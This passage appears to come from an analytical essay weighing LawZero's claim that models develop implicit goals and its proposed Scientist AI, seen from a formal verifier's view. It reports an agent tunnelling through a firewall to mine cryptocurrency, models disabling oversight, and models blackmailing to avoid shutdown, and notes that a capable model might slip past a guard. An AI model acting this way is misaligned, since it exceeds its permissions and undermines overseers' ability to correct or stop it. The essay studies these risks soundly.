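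LawZero cites a December 2025 report by Alibaba researchers that one of their agents had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. In experiments by other researchers, models have disabled oversight mechanisms when told to achieve a goal at all costs, and have resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. LawZero concludes that patches won't solve the problem, because developers can't reliably suppress a drive that training has built deeply into a model.

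These cases are good evidence that models sometimes pursue aims their designers didn't intend, but weaker evidence for a single underlying cause. LawZero acknowledges that the studies mostly identify signs of implicit agency without tracing its source, that some of the experiments were contrived, and that Claude stopped blackmailing when researchers directed it to put ethical principles first. Nobody has shown that such an instruction would be enough in every other case.

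For a verifier, the distinction matters even if LawZero is wrong about the cause. She can read an explicit loop and prove when it stops, just as she can read the keeper's rules. An unintended goal isn't written in any line of code, so she can't state a property of it and check whether it holds. She could instead put a guard between the model and the world to limit what the model does, whatever its goals. But a capable model with an unwanted goal might find actions that the guard mistakenly permits, much as a better planner could find the errors in the cake robot's safety module.

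LawZero's answer is to build a system, called Scientist AI, that never acquires such goals. Its core learns to estimate whether statements about the world are true. LawZero argues that there is no reason for it to become goal-seeking, since it isn't trained to reproduce human writing for its own sake. This claim has the form "under assumption A, the system has property P", where A is about what this kind of training produces. LawZero gives reasons to expect A to hold, but no proof or experiment, and leaves open whether the design will work in practice.
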